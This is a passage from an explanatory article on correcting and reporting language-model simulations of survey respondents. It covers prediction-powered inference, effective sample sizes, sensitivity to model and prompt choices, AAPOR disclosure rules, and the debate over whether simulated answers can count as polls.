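Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. For example, someone who knows last year's harvest for every farm could estimate this year's average by visiting 200 farms and adding their average change to last year's overall average. PPI extends the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and works with predictions from any model.

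Each quantity needs its own rectifier. For example, the rectifier for a regression slope depends on how the model's errors vary with the predictor. Correcting the overall estimate therefore leaves the simulated gap between two groups as wrong as before and doesn't change the individual simulated answers.

The method works very well when predictions are good. In one of the paper's tests, a computer model classified images of galaxies. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with PPI and 449 without it. Opinions are much harder to predict from a list of traits than galaxy shapes are from images.

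### An example with 200 people

Suppose 200 randomly chosen people answer a question about a policy, and 52% favour it. When a model answers as the same 200 people, 60% of its answers are in favour, and its answer differs from the person's in 20% of cases. When it answers as 10,000 other people, 61% of its answers are in favour.

The rectifier is 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08, so the corrected estimate is 0.61 − 0.08 = 0.53.

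The model wrongly answers "favour" for 14% of the sample and "oppose" for 6%, which gives the 20% mismatch and the eight-point bias. The variance of the differences is 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.1936, so the standard error is √(0.1936/200 + 0.238/10,000) = 0.0315, compared with 0.0353 for the 200 human answers alone. The correction reduces the margin of error from 6.9 points to 6.2.

The effective sample size is 0.2496/0.0315², or about 250, so the 10,000 simulated answers have done the work of about 50 more people.

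A refinement improves on this. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the simulated answers a weight, *λ*:

*θ* = (human average) + *λ* × (simulated average for the *N* others − simulated average for the *n* sampled people).

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The weight that minimises the variance is

*λ* = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*f*)].

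In the example this is 0.148/(1.02 × 0.24), or about 0.60. The estimate barely changes, at 0.526, but the standard error falls to 0.0283 and the effective sample size rises to about 310.

### Why a weak prediction adds so little

With the best weight, the variance of the estimate can be written as

σ² × [(1 − *ρ*²)/*n* + *ρ*²/(*n* + *N*)],

where σ² is the variance of people's answers and *ρ* is the correlation across people between real and simulated answers. The model can predict a share *ρ*² of the variation between people, and for this share it is as if all *n* + *N* people had answered. For the rest, only the *n* real answers count.

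The table shows the effective sample size of 200 human respondents when their answers are combined with 10,000 simulated ones. The last column assumes that the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones.

| Correlation | Effective sample, best weight | Effective sample, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 123 |
| 0.4 | 237 | 164 |
| 0.6 | 309 | 244 |
| 0.8 | 537 | 476 |
| 0.9 | 971 | 909 |

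A correlation of 0.20, roughly what Peng's digital twins achieved on new topics, adds only about 4%, the equivalent of eight people. In that row, the original method is much worse than using no model, because subtracting a poor prediction from each answer adds more noise than it removes.

The formula does not include the model's average error, because the rectifier removes it. A model that is 20 points too high for everyone is as useful as an unbiased one with the same correlation. Anyone planning to correct a simulation therefore needs to know how well its answers predict differences between people, not how close its percentages are to the human ones.

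### Fine-tuning or correction?

Researchers can also use human answers to fine-tune the model. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested how best to divide the answers between fine-tuning and correcting the model's estimates. It used GPT-4o mini and three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The models estimated Americans' average daily calorie intake in a 2015–2016 health survey and the average answers to two questions from Pew's American Trends Panel in 2024. One question asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of decisions.

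The table gives the average error across the three questions, as a percentage of the true value, with 100 people in the calibration sample. The last column shows the range of gains in effective sample size.

| Simulation method | Uncorrected | Corrected, weight of 1 | Corrected, best weight | Gain, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier waves of the survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1.0–2.8% |
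| Fine-tuned on other survey data | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1.3–1.9% |
| Demographic personas | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 2.6–6.1% |
| Personas based on past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 1.0–14.2% |

The fall in error from 35–86% to 3–5% is less impressive than it looks, because the corrected estimates came mostly from the 100 human answers, whose average is unbiased without any model. The best weights on the simulation averaged about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The remaining errors are also about as large as chance would produce. If answers to the living-standards question have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 100 people will typically miss the true value of 3.16 by about 3%. The last column shows the simulation's own contribution, which was negative for every method at a weight of 1.

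Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers to the dietary question between fine-tuning and correction in different proportions. The error was lowest when they used 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. It averaged 1.2% when they used 200 or fewer for fine-tuning, 1.9% when they used 400, and 3.0% when they used 600 or more. The gain in effective sample size rose from 0.3% to 1.2% as they used more answers for fine-tuning.

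These gains must be relative to the people left over for correction, since a model this weak couldn't make 200 answers more precise than 1,000. On that reading, a 0.3% gain makes 800 answers about as precise as 802, so averaging all 1,000 answers would have been more precise than any of the splits. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the same model will answer many other questions, and the paper recommends it for follow-up questions.

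If a researcher trains the model and measures its error on the same people's answers, the model will seem unusually accurate and the rectifier will be too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead proposes splitting the human sample into, say, ten parts, training on nine, measuring the error on the tenth, and rotating until every part has served as the test. Every answer then helps with both training and correction, and the resulting estimates were consistently more precise than those from a single split.

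### Mixing people and simulations on a budget

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) uses PPI to plan studies. It treats human subjects as the gold standard and simulated answers as cheap observations that may carry some information. A "PPI correlation" measures how informative the simulated answers are, and a power analysis finds the best mix of human and simulated subjects for a given budget.

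At the prices mentioned earlier, about $4.50 for an interview and a cent for a simulated questionnaire, a budget of $900 pays for 200 interviews. If the researcher wants to estimate a single percentage and the correlation is 0.6, the best plan is 193 interviews and about 3,100 simulated answers, which together are as precise as 292 interviews. If the correlation is 0.2, the best plan is 198 interviews and about 860 simulated answers, which are as precise as 204 interviews, a gain of four that hardly justifies the added complexity. The researcher also has to know the correlation in advance, which usually means running a pilot with people.

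Broska and his co-authors tested the design on moral dilemmas. Hullman and colleagues report that the test combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that 13% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

Experiments may be a better use for the method, because effects are often small and detecting them takes thousands of people. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka extend the design to randomised experiments in which researchers have predictions for everyone but observe only some people's answers. They released software for it in June 2026. Suppose a message raises support by five points among the people observed, while the model predicts a rise of 14 points for them and 15 for everyone. The corrected effect is 15 − (14 − 5), or six points.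 The correction removes most of the exaggeration that makes simulated experiments misleading, but the interval will still be wide if few people took part.

### Questions that nobody has answered

PPI cannot correct a question that has no human answers, because the rectifier is calculated from those answers. Borrowing a rectifier from another question is risky when errors vary as much between questions as they did for Verasight's THESEUS, where they ranged from about 2 to 13 points.

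Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) propose an alternative in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* They leave the simulated average alone and widen its interval to reflect the model's record on similar questions. They do this by limiting how many simulated answers count:

1. Collect past questions that people have answered, and have the model answer each of them many times.
2. For each possible number of simulated answers, *k*, calculate a slightly widened confidence interval for every question.
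3. Check how often the human average falls outside the interval, which happens more as *k* grows.
4. Choose the largest *k* at which the human average falls outside no more than 2.5% of the intervals, provided that every smaller *k* also passes.
5. Generate that many answers to the new question and report the interval.

The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages contain sampling error. When an interval misses the true value, the human average is about equally likely to fall on either side of that value, so comparing the interval with the human average detects only about half of the misses.

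After an adjustment for the widening, *k* also estimates how many human respondents the model is equivalent to. Huang and colleagues compare a model to a call centre staffed by a fixed number of real people. Calling a million times would measure those people's opinions very precisely but provide no further information about the rest of the population.

When the simulated answers to a yes-or-no question are about evenly split, the model is worth roughly 0.96/e² people, where e is the error, written as a proportion, that the model stays within on 95% of questions. If that error is 10 percentage points, the model is worth about 96 people, and if it is 15 points, about 43, because random samples of those sizes have the same margins of error.

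The researchers tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, on 385 opinion questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and 412 school mathematics questions. They used three-fifths of the questions to choose *k* and the rest to check it, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The estimated share of intervals that missed was consistently close to the target or below it. The number of human respondents a model could stand in for varied substantially between models and between the two subjects.

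### What a guarantee across questions promises

"95%" means different things in these two methods. With PPI, if a researcher repeated the study many times with new samples of people, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true answer to that question. With the method of Huang and colleagues, about 95% of intervals contain the true answer across many questions, but the interval for a given question may miss it almost every time the study is repeated.

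Suppose 90% of the questions in a bank are on familiar topics, where the intervals contain the true value 99% of the time, and 10% are on unfamiliar topics, where they contain it 59% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59%, or 95%, but a researcher who uses the model only for unfamiliar topics will get 59% coverage.

The guarantee assumes that the new question is drawn at random from the same bank as the calibration questions. This assumption is doubtful because researchers tend to simulate a question when nobody has asked anything like it. For example, it would fail for a question about an event after the model's training if all the calibration questions were about older issues.

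The coverage that the proof guarantees also depends on the number of past questions, *m*, and is at least about 95% − √(2/*m*). For 231 questions, three-fifths of the Pew set, this is only 86%, and guaranteeing 94% would take 20,000 questions. Actual coverage can be much higher than this minimum, as it was in the tests, but a researcher with 30 past questions has very little assurance.

Researchers can satisfy the assumption by defining the full set of questions first. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Benjamin Manning and John Horton that did this for economic games. A survey researcher with 300 draft questions could randomly choose 60, put them to people, and use the answers to estimate the model's typical error on the other 240. This works even if the model has memorised some of the questions, because the random choice makes the 60 representative of the rest. However, it does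 not identify which of the model's 240 estimates are badly wrong.

### Small groups

If only 10 of the 200 people in the earlier example are women over 70, the margin of error for that group is about 31 points using their answers alone and 25 points after the best correction. The 25-point figure is optimistic because the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same 10 people. Under standard assumptions, estimating the weight increases the variance by about 0.5% with 200 people and 6% with 20. The 6% increase would more than cancel the gain from a correlation of 0.20.

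Applying the overall correction to every group can make the estimates for some groups worse. When Krsteski and colleagues did this with a fine-tuned model, the error in estimated calorie intake fell for six of the seven groups they report but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Before the correction, the error was much larger for men (13.9%), so a single shift could not correct the estimates for both sexes. Kim's correction, which lets the error vary with age, is a compromise, but it requires the errors to follow a simple pattern.

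### Opinions that change

A rectifier measures the model's error at one moment. Suppose support for the policy in the example falls from 52% to 45% after a scandal, but the model's estimate stays at 61% because its training ended earlier. Subtracting last year's eight-point rectifier gives 53%. That is eight points too high, outside the stated margin of about six points.

A small new sample may not show that the old rectifier is out of date. With 100 new people, the difference between the old and new rectifiers has a standard error of about 5.4 points, so a test would detect an eight-point change only about a third of the time. Correcting the simulation using only recent answers is safer, but it requires paying for a new calibration sample whenever opinion may have changed.

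### Biased calibration samples

PPI moves the simulation towards the people in the calibration sample, whether or not they are representative. If the 200 people are volunteers who are five points more supportive than others with the same traits, their average will be 57% instead of 52%. The rectifier shrinks to three points and the corrected estimate becomes 58%, so the whole five-point bias remains.

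The extra precision then makes the interval less likely to contain the true value. With a five-point bias, the ordinary interval from 200 people would contain it about 71% of the time, and the narrower interval from the best-weighted correction only about 58% of the time.

Ordinary survey weights can fix a known imbalance, such as too many graduates. Egami's version of the method also lets researchers select some people more often than others, if they know each person's chance of selection. For convenience samples, Hullman and colleagues point to an approach by Luke Guerdan and colleagues that combines weighting with predictions and remains valid if either the weighting model or the prediction model is right. If both are wrong, because the volunteers differ in ways nobody recorded, the bias remains.

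## How much depends on the model and prompt, and what should be disclosed?

The choice of model and prompt can change a simulated result by far more than its stated margin of error. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025), 252 ways of simulating the same 85 people produced correlations between two attitudes that ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Since June 2026, the leading US association of pollsters has required its members to label simulated answers and barred them from calling these answers a poll. But members can still run hundreds of versions of a simulation and report only one.

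### What the margin of error leaves out

A researcher who simulates 1,000 people and finds 52% in favour of a policy might report a margin of error of plus or minus three points. That margin describes how much the result would vary if the same model answered the same prompt as another 1,000 personas. It leaves out the effects of the choice of model and version, the wording of the persona, the order of the answer options, the temperature, and the method of turning the model's output into an answer. Question wording and option order affect human surveys too, but the choice of model is an extra source of variation in simulated ones.

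Researchers can measure this variation by deciding on a grid of reasonable choices in advance and running every combination. Suppose a grid has two models, two persona formats (a list of traits or a short life story) and two option orders, with 1,000 personas in each run. The results might look like this:

| Persona and first option | Model A, in favour | Model B, in favour |
|---|---|---|
| List, "Favour" first | 52% | 61% |
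| List, "Oppose" first | 47% | 57% |
| Life story, "Favour" first | 55% | 63% |
| Life story, "Oppose" first | 50% | 59% |

Across the eight runs, support averages 55.5% and ranges from 47% to 63%. The standard deviation between runs is 5.6 points, while the standard error of each run is only 1.6 points. Changing the model moves the result by 9 points on average and accounts for 75% of the variance between runs. Reversing the options moves it by 4.5 points (19% of the variance), and changing the persona format moves it by 2.5 points (6%).

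The researcher could report that support averaged 55.5% across eight preset versions, with a range of 47% to 63% and a sampling margin of ±3 points for each version. Pooling the 8,000 answers and reporting a margin of about one point would hide most of the variation.

The range is not a confidence interval, because both models may share a bias and real support could be 40%. The average also depends on what the researcher put in the grid, since adding a third model that gives 70% would raise it. A grid shows how much the result depends on the researcher's choices, but measuring how far the result is from the truth requires human answers.

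A grid should contain only choices that the researcher would defend individually. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that can vary the order of questions and options, relabel A/B/C as 1/2/3, and remove "Don't know" or the middle option of a scale. Removing either option would also affect human respondents' answers, so those two changes belong in the grid only if the researcher is unsure which format the human survey would use.

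### 252 simulations of the same people

Cummins used answers to two psychological questionnaires, one measuring the belief that people generally get what they deserve and the other comparing gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The 252 configurations combined nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, with different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail, and three ways of grouping the questions.

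Among the 85 people, the two attitudes had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated correlations averaged 0.21, which is close, but individual configurations were often far off. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo with detailed demographics and a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature gave a correlation of −0.18 at 1.5 and zero at 0.5.

Chance explains some of this variation, because a sample of 85 is small. If every configuration had the same underlying correlation of 0.21, the 232 usable results would probably have fallen between about −0.1 and 0.5. The actual range was about twice as wide.

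The correlation in the human data is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. Cummins therefore repeatedly split the people into two halves and used one half to predict the correlation in the other. The typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations, so a typical configuration was almost as informative as about 42 people. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one configuration had a smaller error than the human half, although on average only 45% of configurations did. A researcher who chose a configuration after seeing the human answers could therefore almost always claim that simulation works better than a small survey.

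No configuration was best throughout. In a second study, Cummins repeated Argyle's test of how 11 answers from the 2016 American National Election Studies relate to one another, using 500 respondents, four models and 66 configurations, of which 53 produced enough answers to analyse. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of relationships ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for Argyle's original GPT-3 data. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when given full information about each person and a temperature of 1.5. The same model, with full demographics and at that temperature, had estimated the correlation in the first study less accurately than about three-quarters of the configurations. Newer models were not reliably better in either study.

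### When results are more stable

Changing the temperature or the prompt sometimes has little effect. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues tried three temperatures in their simulation of Europeans' attitudes to AI at work, and the average and spread of each model's answers stayed nearly the same. *LLMs as survey respondents* found only small differences between several prompts that all told the model to answer consistently. Both tests varied one setting at a time, so they could not detect whether some choices matter more in combination. Temperature had a larger effect in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, where lowering it increased the average error with every prompting method.

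Changing the model or prompt may alter the size of a large difference without changing its direction. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh built a grid of 2,592 combinations and analysed 600 specifications across six models, using three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans had a consistent direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variance in answers and the choice of model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. Researchers therefore can't use the results from one question to decide which choices to vary for another.

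The simulated party gaps were also about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the real ones on the well-posed questions, even though most of the specifications agreed on the direction. A result can stay the same across many prompts because it is true or because the models share an error.

### Paraphrases and false positives

Companies often use simulated consumers to compare two messages, and the wording of each message is another arbitrary choice. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had ten models from the Mistral-3 and Qwen-3 families answer as shoppers who saw paraphrases of a message about buying sneakers. They divided 50 paraphrases into two sets and tested whether the shoppers preferred one set to the other. Because both sets conveyed the same message, a test at the 5% level should have found a preference only 5% of the time. Two standard tests found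 one more than 80% of the time in some settings.

The standard tests treat each persona as independent evidence. But if a phrase such as "new trainers" makes a model more likely to say yes, it does so for most personas at once. Adding personas then makes a result caused by the wording look more statistically certain.

Helm and Priebe's solution treats the paraphrase as the unit of evidence:

1. Pair the paraphrases of message A with those of message B, and calculate the average difference between the two across all personas for each pair.
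2. Average these differences.
3. Randomly reverse the signs of the differences many times, recalculating the average each time.
4. Count how often the recalculated average is at least as far from zero as the real one. This share is the p-value.

With five pairs, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs, and at least two of them (the observed pattern and its mirror image) are as extreme as the result. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32, or 6.25%, so five pairs cannot give a significant result at the 5% level. Six pairs can reach 3.1%, but detecting modest differences takes more pairs. Helm and Priebe found that, for a fixed budget, adding paraphrases was nearly always more useful than repeating the same prompts.

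The test cannot correct for the choice of model. When the researchers compared sneakers with boots, both the size and the direction of the preference varied between models, even within the same family.

### Silent updates, archived models and preregistration

A company can change a commercial model without telling its users. *Probable but Not Valid* notes that new versions don't always shift results in the same direction, and that most studies of simulated respondents report only one version of each model. The ChatGPT thermometer study, *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, got significantly different results from the same prompt over three months.

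Model updates are especially a problem for tracking opinion over time. If the personas, prompt and settings stay the same and the model has no web access, a lasting change in the simulated percentages can come only from a change in the model. Suppose simulated approval of a president rises from 48% to 52% after an update. The developer may have trained the new version on recent polls or changed how it handles political questions. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to rerun a fixed set of test prompts periodically and to use outside data to tell real changes in opinion from changes in the model.

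Researchers can avoid unannounced updates by using a model with downloadable weights, because they can archive a copy and run it again years later. The archive should also include the prompts, settings, software versions and raw answers. Different hardware or software can still alter some of the output. The strongest commercial models may be more accurate, but their developers can withdraw them, and others can then recheck the analysis only if the researchers archived the raw answers.

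Cummins recommends preregistering the purpose of the simulation, the human data it must match, the measure of success and the set of configurations. If human answers are available, researchers can choose a configuration on one part of them and test it on another. The separate test is needed because the best of hundreds of configurations on a small sample mostly fits well by chance. For the 85 people, the configuration Cummins chose missed the correlation by only 0.003 in the half used to choose it, but by 0.381 in the other half. For the 500 election respondents, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

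Preregistration is weaker protection for simulations than for human studies. Simulations cost little and leave no public record, so a researcher could run hundreds and then register the one they prefer. Registering predictions before the human survey, as in the Baltimore study, at least keeps the human answers from influencing that choice.

### What professional bodies require

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has the most detailed rules. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, "participants" and "respondents" are human beings. Terms such as "poll" and "survey" imply that people are the primary source of the data, and researchers should not use them for data created by AI. Anyone who includes simulated answers in a study of public opinion must also:

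- identify them as AI-generated and, in a mixed sample, make clear that not all participants were human
- describe how they were generated
- report the number of human responses from each source
- state what AI did, and how and at which steps researchers checked its output, or disclose that this is unknown
- acknowledge the limitations of the AI tools.

Researchers must disclose all this when they release the results to the public or a client. Members pledge to follow the Code, and AAPOR expects other survey researchers to follow it too. AAPOR will also stop reviewing the Code on a fixed five-year cycle so that it can respond faster to developments in AI, according to its summary of the amendments (AAPOR, 2026).

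The Code does not explicitly require researchers to disclose the model's name or version, or results from other models and prompts. A researcher could describe in two sentences how the answers were generated and never mention that another model reversed the finding.

Rothschild and colleagues go further in their AAPOR task force report, suggesting that researchers also disclose the model and version, the dates of use, whether the model remembered earlier answers, any fine-tuning, known biases and the reasons for choosing that model. They urge journals to make these "enhanced disclosures" a condition of publication. They also recommend testing whether conclusions change with different prompts and models, though this advice is not part of the Code.

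The task force advises against reporting the number of AI instances because the instances are not independent and their number depends on technical details. This would rule out advertising a study as having "10,000 simulated respondents". The Code has specific rules on margins of error for random samples and for volunteer samples, but none for a wholly simulated sample. However, it forbids members from knowingly implying more confidence than their methods justify, and a one-point margin of error based only on 10,000 simulated answers would imply too much.

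Other guidance is more general. The 2019 edition of ISO 20252, an international quality standard for market and opinion research, predates silicon samples. In 2024, ESOMAR, an international association for market research, published 20 questions for buyers to ask suppliers of AI-based services. The questions can help buyers spot a weak method, but they set no accuracy threshold. Courtright's *Code in Action*, written for the Insights Association, a US trade body, says companies should adopt synthetic data deliberately and transparently.

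NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, states its position in the title of an article, *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. A second article, *A Framework-Driven Approach to Responsible AI in Survey Research*, calls for human oversight and for using AI only where it suits the purpose. Pew Research Center does not simulate public opinion, but it lets its researchers use AI to write code or sort people's written answers into categories, according to *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026). Pew promises to describe any meaningful use of this kind in a report's methodology section. Both organisations run panels of real people, so they have an interest in the outcome of this debate as well as expertise.

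### Fabricated polls are a different problem

In October 2026, AAPOR (2026) condemned an organisation that had admitted producing fake polls. This was probably Wedgewood Polls, since the date matches its admission. Wedgewood's numbers had reached the polling averages of the *New York Times* and other outlets. According to *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026), Wedgewood said it had fabricated almost all its data for an "experimental project". It did not present the numbers as a simulation by a language model. In an August statement about an earlier case, AAPOR (2026) likewise objected that the responses were "simply made up". We can't infer from either case what AAPOR thinks of a properly labelled simulation. But a company that published simulated answers as though people had given them would mislead readers in the same way.

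The Wedgewood case also shows a weakness of disclosure rules. Before using Wedgewood's polls, the *Times* asked the firm who ran it, how it drew and weighted its samples, and who paid for the polls, and the firm answered. Disclosure helps readers judge honest researchers, but catching dishonest ones takes independent checks, such as proof that the interviews happened.

### Can a simulation be a poll?

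In March 2026, Axios reported a survey in which 88% of Americans considered maternal mortality a serious problem. Aaru, the company behind it, had interviewed computer agents instead of people, which was disclosed in a note at the bottom of the release. The polling site FiftyPlusOne responded by excluding all results from simulated respondents from its averages, even when the sample also included humans.

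FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is Pew's objection that polling means asking people, not predicting their answers. The second is that averaging polls works partly because different pollsters make different errors, while simulations often draw on the same texts and earlier polls, so their errors are likely to be similar. If pollsters then rely on simulations that were based on polls, the results could stop reflecting what people actually think. FiftyPlusOne concedes that simulations are useful for many purposes, can come close to real opinion, and may soon become very accurate.

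Defenders of simulation can argue that every published poll result now depends on a model. Pollsters weight their samples, estimate who will vote and assume that the people who answered resemble those who did not. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) also produces estimates for population subgroups with no respondents. The same point applies to qualitative research. Karpas (2026) observes in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* that human focus groups were always an imperfect simulation of the public.

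This reply is right that polls aren't pure measurement, but the two methods still aren't equivalent. A poll's model adjusts people's answers to the question, so the result changes if enough people change their minds. A wholly simulated result has no such connection to current opinion. Rothschild and colleagues add that MRP works from observed answers under stated assumptions, while a prompted language model may extrapolate in ways that nobody can inspect. They accept simulation for finding faults in a questionnaire, but acknowledge that researchers have not agreed when, if ever, it can replace people's answers. Defenders of simulation have to concede that even if it has a good record on old questions, someone still has to ask people to find out whether opinion has changed recently.

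Studies that combine human and simulated answers are the hardest to classify. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, 200 people and 10,000 simulated answers together were as precise as about 250 people. People supplied 2% of the answers but about 80% of the effective sample. FiftyPlusOne would exclude this estimate because it includes simulated respondents. Under AAPOR's Code, a study can be called a "poll" only if people are the "primary source" of the data, but the Code does not specify how to measure that. The study would be disqualified if the measure were share of answers, but not if it were share of the effective sample. Using the effective sample makes more sense, because the researcher could generate another 10,000 simulated answers without learning much more about the public.
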